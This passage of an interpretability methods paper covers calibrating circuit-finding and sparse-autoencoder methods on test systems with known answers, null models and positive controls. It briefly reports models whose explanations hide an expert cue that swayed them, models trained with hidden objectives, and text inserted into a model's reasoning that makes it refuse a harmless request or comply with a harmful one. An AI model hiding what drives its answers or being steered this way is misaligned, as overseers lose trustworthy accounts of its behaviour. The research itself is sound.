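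The paper recommends judging explanations as useful models, with no single correct one. The researcher declares which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how its answers will be scored. Once these are set, which explanation does best is a matter of fact, and its error L is a legitimate target for an error budget. A researcher can still choose questions that favour a pet theory, but readers can at least see the choice.

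Joshi and colleagues object that success on a chosen set of questions is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass those questions but fail where it matters. In the two-pathway network, the explanation that A alone produces the behaviour correctly answers every question about ordinary inputs. But an engineer who relies on it and removes A to switch the behaviour off will find that nothing changes. If someone will use a claim to control a model, the declared questions have to include the interventions that person plans to make.

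## Calibrating a method on models with known mechanisms

After specifying the quantity a claim is about, the researcher has to find out how well the method measures it. Calibration means testing the method on a system whose answer is known, as the muon experiment's physicists did when they checked their field probes against a standard for water. For a neural network, the researcher builds a model with a known mechanism, runs the method on it, and counts what the method missed and what it wrongly reported. The researcher then uses those error rates to correct results from real models.

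Suppose a test network has 1,000 connections, 20 of which form its circuit. (These figures are invented.) A method reports 25 connections, and 16 of them belong to the circuit. It has missed 4 of 20, a miss rate m of 0.2, and wrongly reported 9 of the other 980, a false-find rate f of 0.0092. On a real network with N = 10,000 connections, the method reports n = 180. If the real circuit has T connections, then

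n = (1 − m)T + f(N − T)

and therefore

T = (n − fN) / (1 − m − f)

which is about 112. Only about 89 of the 180 reported connections are then in the circuit. That is half of them, compared with 64% in the test network, because circuit connections are rarer in the larger one. The estimate is also rough. Nine false finds have a statistical uncertainty of about three, which by itself allows T to be anywhere from 73 to 150.

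All of this assumes that the error rates are the same in both networks, and how plausible that is depends on the test system.

### Networks built to follow a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability researchers to lens makers who have never been able to look at a familiar object through their microscope. Its compiler turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far were "x". In the compiled network, one component marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to each position. The weights follow from the program, so the researcher knows the whole mechanism in advance.

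A compiled network is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights are zero, and each variable has its own directions in the activations. Researchers believe that trained networks pack many features into overlapping directions, called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to compress their activations into fewer dimensions. The "x" program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A program for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs. It seemed to encode each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for every possible position. Training had made the network more realistic, but the known mechanism no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a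 minimum requirement.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training they replaced a step's value with its value on another input, did the same to the assigned component, and penalised the network if its output differed from the program's. An earlier version of this procedure let unassigned components influence the output, so they also penalised any change in the output when they replaced an unassigned component's activation. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's do.

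They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random circuit connection above a random connection outside the circuit (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). ACDC, the pruning algorithm described earlier, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but a variant that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the variant is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks could easily have missed a modest difference.

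Edge attribution patching may have done poorly partly because of the test networks. The method relies on gradients, and these networks had very small ones, possibly because they were trained until they made no errors. Gupta and colleagues also concede that the circuits used as the known answer may not be entirely correct. When they set activations to zero instead of replacing them with values from other inputs, components outside the circuit also affected the output. But they add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

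### Benchmark tasks on real language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare methods on four open language models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In one task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives somebody an apple, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Nobody knows the true circuits of these models, so the benchmark scores behaviour. If M is the model's preference for the right answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

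F = (M(circuit) − M(empty)) / (M(full model) − M(empty))

where "empty" is the model with every component patched. The distance score is the average of |1 − F| over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained one small network with a known circuit for the apple task, on which they could use the ranking score.

| Method | Known circuit, ranking score (1 is best) | GPT-2 Small, distance (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, distance (0 is best) |
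|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching did worse than guessing on the known circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave it too few examples because it is slow. They also note that it tests each connection separately and may misjudge the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which looks for components with similar outputs and inputs, scored about as well as edge attribution patching on the known circuit and far worse on GPT-2. Scores on the known circuit therefore predicted scores on the real models poorly. But the scores also measure different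 things. As the two-pathway network showed, a method could do well on GPT-2 and still find the wrong circuit.

Results do not always carry over between real models either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports how later methods did on the same benchmark. One method, which traces whole paths through the network, had a distance of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen-2.5 for the same apple task. Another method resampled the training examples and dropped connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample. Its distance was within 0.03 of the best earlier result in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In the ninth, multiple-choice questions in Llama, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

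MIB also tests whether a method can locate a single variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researcher replaces the supposed carry features with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, and the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method, which learns its features from labelled examples of the variable, produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Llama and 31% in Gemma 2, averaged over layers. These low scores could mean that the method missed the carry, or that the models add without carrying a 1. Telling these apart requires a network with a known mechanism. SAE features did no better overall than the network's own neurons. On easy science questions in Gemma 2, interventions on the variable that holds the answer worked 70% of the time with SAE features and 82% with neurons.

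### Activations with planted features

Compiled and trained test networks run one small program each, which gives an SAE too few features to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network and generate the activations directly:

h = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is the direction of a planted feature, each c is its strength on this sample (usually zero), and b is a constant. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, and some tend to occur together. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs can represent only 4,096 features, because SAEs trained on language models probably also represent fewer features than the model has.

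Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each SAE feature to the planted feature closest to it in direction, then test how well it detects that feature. Their F1 score combines the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct with the share of the planted feature's activations that it detects. The best SAE design reached about 0.88. Simple probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 on the same kind of activations, so the activations contained enough information for the SAEs to score higher.

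One design, matching pursuit, picks its active features one after another. It reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed those features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved and its recovery got worse, which suggests that it relied on accidental overlaps between features.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found a wider gap between reconstruction and recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if its direction had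 a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a direction the SAE learned. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK activates the same number of features on every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule left less room for alternative solutions.

They then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

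### Random directions in real models

Nobody can count the recovered features on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared normal SAEs with restricted ones trained on the same Gemma 2 activations. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could move at most 37 degrees from its start. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, so even with 73,728 random directions, there is practically no chance that one starts within 37 degrees of a given feature. A third version learned the directions but had a fixed encoder, the part that determines which inputs activate each feature. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

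| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 37° of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. Automated feature descriptions were about as accurate for the 37-degree version as for the fully trained SAE.

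The paper's statistical tests only partly support its claim that the handicapped SAEs "match" the trained ones. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Still, many of the gaps are small, so a good score on its own is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

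TopK did not repeat its success with planted features here, since its handicapped versions also scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the success was an artefact of the artificial setting. But they base this on scores that, by their own argument, cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features, so TopK may still recover more of them than other designs do.

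### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can calibrate benchmark scores too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six benchmarks from SAEBench, a widely used suite, and ran versions of three of them on activations with planted features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and added one whose 4,096 features had exactly the right directions and strengths, so a sound benchmark should rank it first.

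The spurious correlation removal benchmark starts with a biased probe, such as one trained to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is male. It deletes the ten SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 deletions instead of ten, the rank correlation between its scores and the SAEs' true quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Scores on another benchmark, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting.

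Sparse probing, which trains a probe on a few SAE features, did better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when the probe could use 16 features. But its simplest version could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% on it, although the average similarity of their features to the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also damaged a real SAE by shuffling its directions, so that each feature was active on the same inputs but had another feature's direction. The shuffled SAE scored almost the same as the original on both probing benchmarks and the automated description benchmark (0.857 against 0.858 in one case). Its editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its scores on the two benchmarks that delete features fell to about zero. Probing accuracy and automated descriptions depend only on when a feature is active, so neither is evidence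 that its direction is right.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as a test system. They simulated the chip down to its 3,510 transistors, treated three video games as its behaviours, and analysed the chip with standard methods from neuroscience.

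When Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time, a little under half of the removals stopped all three games and about as many had no effect. A few hundred stopped only some of the games. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use, so it would be misleading to call one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, even though they had no direct role in producing it. Other analyses found real parts of the design, such as the clock signal. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but did not lead to an understanding of how the chip processes information.

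Ablation in a neural network follows the same logic as removing transistors. The transistor measurements were correct, but it would have been a mistake to infer from "the game stops without this transistor" that the transistor's function is to run the game. Miss rates and false-find rates can reveal that mistake only if the researcher scores the interpretation as well as the list of components.

### Whether a calibration carries over

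Jonas and Kording acknowledged that a chip is not a brain, and a similar objection applies to every test system in this section. If a test system differs from a trained language model in a way that affects the method, the error rates measured on it may not carry over to that model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs rest on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, and in the synthetic data this is true by construction. An SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work in a real model, where the assumption may be false. They also point out that their data reproduce several patterns from real models. For example, SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes do, and Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few features must reconstruct the activations on their own, find good features despite poor reconstruction. But they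 admit that nobody knows realistic values for the number of features or the strength of their correlations, and that real networks may have properties they did not think to include.

The lower-bound argument works only if the test is easier than the real case in every respect that matters. Korznikov and colleagues' data are easier in one respect, because the features occur independently, but probably harder in another, because the features are unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of more than 0.3 to its nearest neighbour. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model of Gemma's size would need around a billion features to reach even that. Crowding may therefore have caused some of the failures, although TopK's 99.9% shows that it did not make recovery impossible. The small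 gradients in InterpBench's networks may likewise have made that test harder for a method than a real model would be.

To measure how much the choice of standard matters, Chanin changed how often the planted features occur and how much their strengths vary. The correlation between the spurious-correlation benchmark and true quality ranged from +0.90 on one version of the data to −0.10 on another. Chanin considers this swing too large for chance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each altered version had only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

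A counterexample from artificial data applies to real models more easily than an error rate does. Korznikov and colleagues' data, however artificial, refute the general rule that an SAE must have found the right features if it explains 70% of the variance. Applying their 7–9% recovery rate to a real SAE would require evidence that the real features are similar in number, frequency and overlap to those in the artificial data.

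### How thermometers were calibrated without a standard

Early thermometer makers had no trusted standard either. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature, which they could measure only with a thermometer. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes how they resolved this circularity.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers on cases with a known answer, which he made by mixing hot and cold water. Equal parts at 0 and 100 degrees should give 50, and he preferred mercury because its readings came closest to such predictions. But the predictions assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, which nobody had shown. The assumption that concepts are directions plays a similar role in planted-feature tests, but only when a researcher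 applies the result to a real model.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers with fewer assumptions by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. He chose air thermometers because they agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air, though this agreement did not prove that they were right.

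The fixed points improved gradually. Using their senses and crude instruments, people established that boiling water is always about equally hot, and used this to mark a scale. With better thermometers, scientists then found that the temperature of boiling water depends on the vessel, among other things, and they switched to the steam above the water, which had a steadier temperature. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which scientists can use an imperfect standard to build a better instrument and then use that instrument to correct the standard.

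Interpretability researchers can already apply Regnault's test. SAEs fail it when training from different random initializations produces largely different features. SAE benchmarks also do poorly. Chanin compared how they rank SAEs and found an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.44 for very different SAEs, but only 0.08 for similar ones, which are the ones developers usually need to compare.

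The analogy is weakest for fixed points. Anyone can boil water, and people knew something about its temperature before they had good thermometers. No trained language model has a mechanism that researchers know independently of the methods they want to test. Researchers worked out the best-known circuits by patching, so using those circuits to calibrate patching would be circular. Models trained to pursue a hidden objective come closer, but researchers know the objective, not the mechanism behind it.

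Without a fixed point, a researcher can calibrate on several test systems that differ in the properties nobody has measured in the real model. The spread of the results then goes into the error budget as a systematic uncertainty. For TopK, recovery fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the feature frequencies changed. With a spread that large, it makes sense to measure the distribution of feature frequencies in the real model before quoting any recovery rate for it.

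## Checking a method with null models and positive controls

Error rates from artificial networks may not carry over to the model a researcher wants to study, but the researcher can run two checks on that model directly. The first uses a null model, which is a version of the studied model, or a random direction in its activations, where there is no effect to find. A sound method should report nothing there. The second uses a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the effect exists. A method that misses it is too insensitive to trust. Either check alone is weak evidence, because a method that never reports an effect passes every null test, and one that always does passes every positive control.

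### The salmon study

The best-known null experiment is a functional MRI scan of a dead salmon, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*. Functional MRI tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in small blocks of the brain called voxels. The researchers showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether each voxel's signal differed between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if p < 0.001, meaning that a voxel with no real response would show a difference that large less than one time in a thousand. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity passed the test, as did a smaller one in its spinal column.

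The false positives come from the number of tests. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so even if none responds to anything, about 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% then requires each voxel to reach p < 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so Bennett and colleagues used two milder corrections. With either one, they found no active voxels in the salmon, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

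People often cite the salmon study as proof that functional MRI is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that its point is narrower, that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. They attribute the misreading to the original paper's only figure, which shows the salmon's results only before correction. They also scanned a second salmon while showing it a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters of apparent activity that disappeared after correction.

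A researcher who searches an SAE for the feature that best separates two kinds of text has the same problem as someone who searches a brain scan, because with so many candidates some can show a large difference by chance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) handles this by shuffling the labels on the texts 200 times and recording the largest difference in average activation over all features each time. These maxima form a null distribution with a mean of 1.43, and none of them reached 31.55, the largest difference in the real data. Because this procedure compares a maximum with other maxima, it accounts for the number of features, and it works even if many of them are correlated.

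Neither kind of correction fixes an estimate inflated by selection. Bennett and colleagues point out that if someone picks voxels because they correlate strongly with a task, then reports that correlation from the same data, the figure will be too high. The same applies to the effect size of an SAE feature picked for scoring highest in a search. Measuring the feature again on new text avoids the problem.

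### A random network that predicts sentiment

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from the fish and reports a similar experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. Méloux and colleagues randomized every weight in the network, so that it had learned nothing, then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which these averages varied were correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen more accurately than guessing.

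Unlike the salmon's clusters, which arose by chance, this result reflects real information about the input. A random network still gives each word its own list of numbers, so the average over a sentence retains some information about which words it contained. A sentence with "terrible" in it probably comes from a negative review, and a probe can learn that from any network that keeps the words distinguishable.

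A correction for multiple comparisons therefore does not help here. Suppose that a probe on the random network labels 65% of 1,000 sentences correctly (an invented figure). If the probe were guessing, its accuracy would have a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. The 15-point lead over guessing is more than nine standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²¹. Even if the researcher had run 10,000 such tests, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷, and more sentences would make it smaller still. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the probe is guessing, but to find out what BERT has learned, the researcher needs to compare the probe's accuracy on BERT with its accuracy on the random network.

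*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The researcher trains the same probe on B random networks and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to the trained BERT with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead of sentiment, only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a simple baseline. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and the random networks pass it on too. The difference between the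 trained network and the random ones is what training added.

The formula also limits how small p can get. With 20 random networks the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. The version of BERT in these experiments has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction across them would require p < 0.0042 for each layer and therefore at least 239 random networks. Comparing the best layer of the trained network with the best layer of each random one, as in the SAE example, needs fewer random networks.

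### Choosing a null

A fully random network is one of several possible null models. These models differ in what they keep from the original experiment, so a result that beats one may not beat another.

| Null | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could chance or overfitting explain the result? |
| Fully random network | The architecture and the text | Does the result depend on training at all? |
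| Random layers, trained word embeddings | The list of numbers the model has learned for each word | Do the layers add anything to the words? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early part of training | Does the result depend on later training? |
| Network trained on another task | The architecture and the effects of training in general | Is the result specific to this task? |
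| Rotated activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Are the individual neurons special? |
| Random direction matched to the activations | The typical spread of the activations | Is this direction different from a typical one? |

The random BERT would pass a shuffled-label test because its activations are related to the real labels but not to shuffled ones. A partly trained checkpoint, by contrast, may already have learned what the researcher is looking for, so if it ties with the final network, that shows only that later training added nothing measurable. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that have random feature directions, which are nulls for the SAE rather than for the network.

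Méloux and colleagues used the null model with trained embeddings and random layers to test a claim about geography. A probe on the language model Pythia-160m can estimate a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. With the trained layers, the figure ended up clearly higher. A comparison with a fully random network would have shown a larger improvement, but much of it would have come from the embeddings.

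Shuffling can fail badly as a null when the quantity of interest varies smoothly. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, studied small networks that learn to solve physical equations, and asked whether their activations represent the separate terms of the equation. Every quantity they tried easily passed a shuffled test. Any network that takes position and time as inputs computes smooth functions of them, and shuffling turns a smooth quantity into a jagged one that no such network could match. They therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as nulls. The diffusion term of the Burgers equation, which describes the formation of shock waves, passed this harder test. A probe recovered it with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.66, while 95% of the null networks stayed below 0.08.

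In another study, shuffled labels were a harder test than random directions. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong answer. This made the models much more likely to choose that answer, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models still used the information about the expert's choice while explaining themselves. In Llama-3.2-3B, a set of directions in the activations recovered this information almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and erasing it had a small but measurable effect on the explanation. The effect was larger than that of random directions with the same typical spread. But directions fitted in the same way to shuffled labels produced 61–76% of the effect. Most of it therefore came from the fitting procedure, and a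 comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed this.

Eftekharizadeh also measured how much each intervention changed the activations, because directions of equal length can still cause edits of different sizes. The edits with real and scrambled labels were about the same size, so the comparison was fair. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the real directions did beat both nulls, but they also changed the activations about three times as much as one null and twelve times as much as the other, which could explain the difference.

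The choice of null can change how many hypotheses survive testing. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, had an AI system propose and test 141 hypotheses about how models of gene activity arrange genes in their activations. Of the 111 hypotheses about a particular kind of structure, about 27 had positive results against the null first chosen for them, but fewer than 15 remained when they had to beat every null. For example, the genes seemed to form loops in 11 of 12 layers when compared with shuffled activations. But none of 24 tests was significant against a null that kept each gene's number of neighbours and changed only which genes those neighbours were.

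Networks of genes with randomly chosen neighbours did about as well as the original. This more naturally suggests that the loops don't depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, although Kendiukhov interprets it as a sign that they do. A null that preserves more of the original structure is harder to beat, but the researcher still has to work out what failing to beat it means.

### Positive controls and how they fail

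If a method finds nothing, either there is nothing to find or the method can't find it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report changes made to their own activations, separates these cases in two steps. It first uses a probe to check that the change leaves a detectable trace, because otherwise the model might have nothing to report. It then runs a model fine-tuned to report such changes through the full pipeline. If that model scores high, a low score for an ordinary model is evidence that the ordinary model can't report the changes.

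Positive controls can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a test of whether removing an SAE feature damages a model's predictions of the matching concept more than its other predictions. As a positive control, the study removed the direction that should matter most for the concept, based on the model's gradients. The test detected 79% and 100% of these removals in two layers of Pythia-160m, but 55% and 7% in two layers of the larger Pythia-410m.

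The 7% detection rate mostly reflects failed controls rather than an insensitive test. In that layer, 93% of the removals damaged the concept less than they damaged everything else, so there was usually no effect for the test to detect. The study relies on the control only where such failures are below 10%, which leaves the two layers of the smaller model. It notes that the same score determines both whether a control is valid and whether the test detected it, so the detection rates depend on that choice.

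*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) had a similar problem. It tests whether the way researchers cut text into excerpts changes which feature descriptions score best. As a positive control, the study repeated a revealing word in each excerpt, which should have changed the ranking. The scores rose, but by similar amounts for all features, so the ranking hardly changed. The test did work on artificial rankings once the planted distortion made up about 60–70% of the score, but its power to detect a distortion in real data is unknown.

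### Instrument failures in one research programme

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) records six measurement failures from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests. Each failure produced a plausible number that at first looked like a finding.

One question in the programme was whether a model's decision to refuse is connected to its representation of morality. Reblitz-Richardson took three directions in the activations associated with moral content and measured what fraction of another direction's length lies in the space they span. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson made the same measurement on moral directions held out from the set. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3, an open language model, these controls scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for a null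 set of random directions matched to the spread of the activations. Since even moral directions score low at this position, a low score for the refusal direction would not be evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

The cause was that the activations there vary in only a few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measures the effective number of dimensions by the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

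where each λ is the variance along one principal direction of the activations. Ten equal variances give a PR of 10, and if one direction has nearly all the variance, the PR is close to 1. At this token it was 14.7. A random direction in a space of that size typically has √(3 / 14.7), or 45%, of its length in any three-dimensional subspace. At the tokens of the request itself, where the PR is about 40, the figure would be 27%. Reblitz-Richardson writes that the controls scored lower than random directions. Since 0.557 is the 95th percentile and a typical random direction scores about 0.45, it is more accurate to say that the two were indistinguishable.

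A low participation ratio is a reason to doubt a token position, but the position may still be usable. The corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has a similarly low ratio, yet its positive controls scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48. A rule based on the ratio alone would have rejected this usable position.

Another failure was in the null model itself. In some language models, a few dimensions of the activations take on very large values. One dimension holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest in OLMo-3 holds 1.4%. Random directions matched to such activations nearly all point the same way. In Qwen, the 95th percentile of the cosine similarity between them was 0.995, so no real pair of directions could have stood out as unusually similar. Reblitz-Richardson fixed this by first rescaling every dimension to the same variance,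 which raised the participation ratio in Qwen from 1.0 to 39. OLMo-3 served as a check on the fix, because it has no such dimensions and its results should not have changed, and they did not.

In one case, rescaling put the refusal direction above its controls (0.20 against 0.10), but deleting the largest dimensions put it below them (0.21 against 0.45–0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concluded that no adjustment of the null could settle the question and that the measurement had to be made at another position or in another format. Such huge activations may affect other methods too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated descriptions of the most important SAE features became more accurate on five models when these activations bypassed the SAE, but less accurate on two others.

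A known total can sometimes serve as the positive control. To find out which parts of OLMo-3 write the refusal direction, Reblitz-Richardson added up the contributions of all the parts and divided the sum by the amount actually present in the activations. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05. The programme's automatic check passed it because the check only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The calculation had left out a step in which OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the activations. Including that step brought the ratio to 0.9999, and the check now also rejects anything above 1.10. The correction also raised the share attributed to the MLP blocks from 0.23 to 0.384, so the mistake had distorted the proportions as well as the total. Even a correct total does not guarantee that the individual contributions are right, because their errors can cancel.

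The programme also produced a result that looked far more certain than it was. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into that reasoning. Text that described a harmless request as harmful could make the model refuse it, but text that excused a harmful request did not make the model comply in any of 7 attempts. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, gave an interval of zero width because any resample of seven failures contains only failures. A common shortcut puts the 95% upper bound on the true success rate at 3/n, which is 0.43 for 7 attempts. Solving (1 − p)⁷ = 0.05 gives the exact bound, 0.35. Under either bound, the data are consistent with the text working a third of the time.

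The comparison was also unfair, because the model already refused those harmful requests so firmly that a small effect could not show up. When Reblitz-Richardson tried a series of increasingly strong excuses, the strongest made the model comply in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 in a repeat of the experiment. An internal measure of refusal also fell steadily along the series, but about one in five random directions showed as large a change, so only the change in behaviour counts as evidence.

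When a measured quantity is already near its limit, it can be hard to tell whether the method has failed. In Llama, Reblitz-Richardson patched in activations from matching requests and recorded the change in refusal. The changes went in both directions, with a standard deviation of 0.31, whereas OLMo-3 had shown a clear average change of −0.083. To check the patching, Reblitz-Richardson measured a second outcome, the model's moral judgement of the request. The same patches shifted this judgement consistently, so they were working. The model already refused 83–100% of these requests, and the scatter grew with the severity of the request, which supports the view that refusal was at its ceiling. The second outcome alone does not prove this, since a patch could carry the information the model uses to judge a request but not the information it uses to refuse one.

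When results scatter this much, a short calculation shows whether collecting more data would help. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at p < 0.05, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With a standard deviation of 0.31, detecting a change as small as OLMo-3's would take (2.8 × 0.31 / 0.083)², or about 110 pairs of requests, but the main test on OLMo-3 had used 23. Reblitz-Richardson had the harder task of estimating a ratio of effects with the stuck refusal score as the denominator. The ratio's interval ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and the calculation showed that no feasible number of pairs would narrow it enough. The programme therefore skipped the run and turned to patches that remove harmful content, where refusal had room to fall. Eftekharizadeh made a similar calculation for each model and reported that one had only 389 of the 429 items needed, which gave a power of 86% instead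 of 90%.

All of this comes from one author's programme on four models, and each failure appeared in only one or two of them. The sixth also depends on the layer at which the researcher intervenes. The record includes only the failures that somebody caught, so we can't tell from it how many the checks miss. They missed at least one for a while. An earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but most of the difference came from the larger activations in late layers, and the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for their size. Someone found the error while rereading the published results.

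## Finding and measuring sources of systematic error

Null models and positive controls test whether a method works on the model being studied. A method can pass both and still return a number that depends heavily on the researcher's choice of prompts, settings and scores. To measure that dependence, the researcher lists every choice that should not matter, changes one at a time, and records how much the result changes. If the researcher knows which setting is right, the result needs a correction. If they know only a range that contains the right setting, the change in the result across that range goes into the error budget as an uncertainty. If no setting is right, they can narrow the claim to the settings tested.

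Barlow, in *Systematic Errors*, a 2002 guide for particle physicists, gives the recipe for a setting with a best value a₀ and an uncertainty σₐ. The physicist runs the analysis at a₀, a₀ + σₐ and a₀ − σₐ, reports the result R(a₀), and takes as its uncertainty

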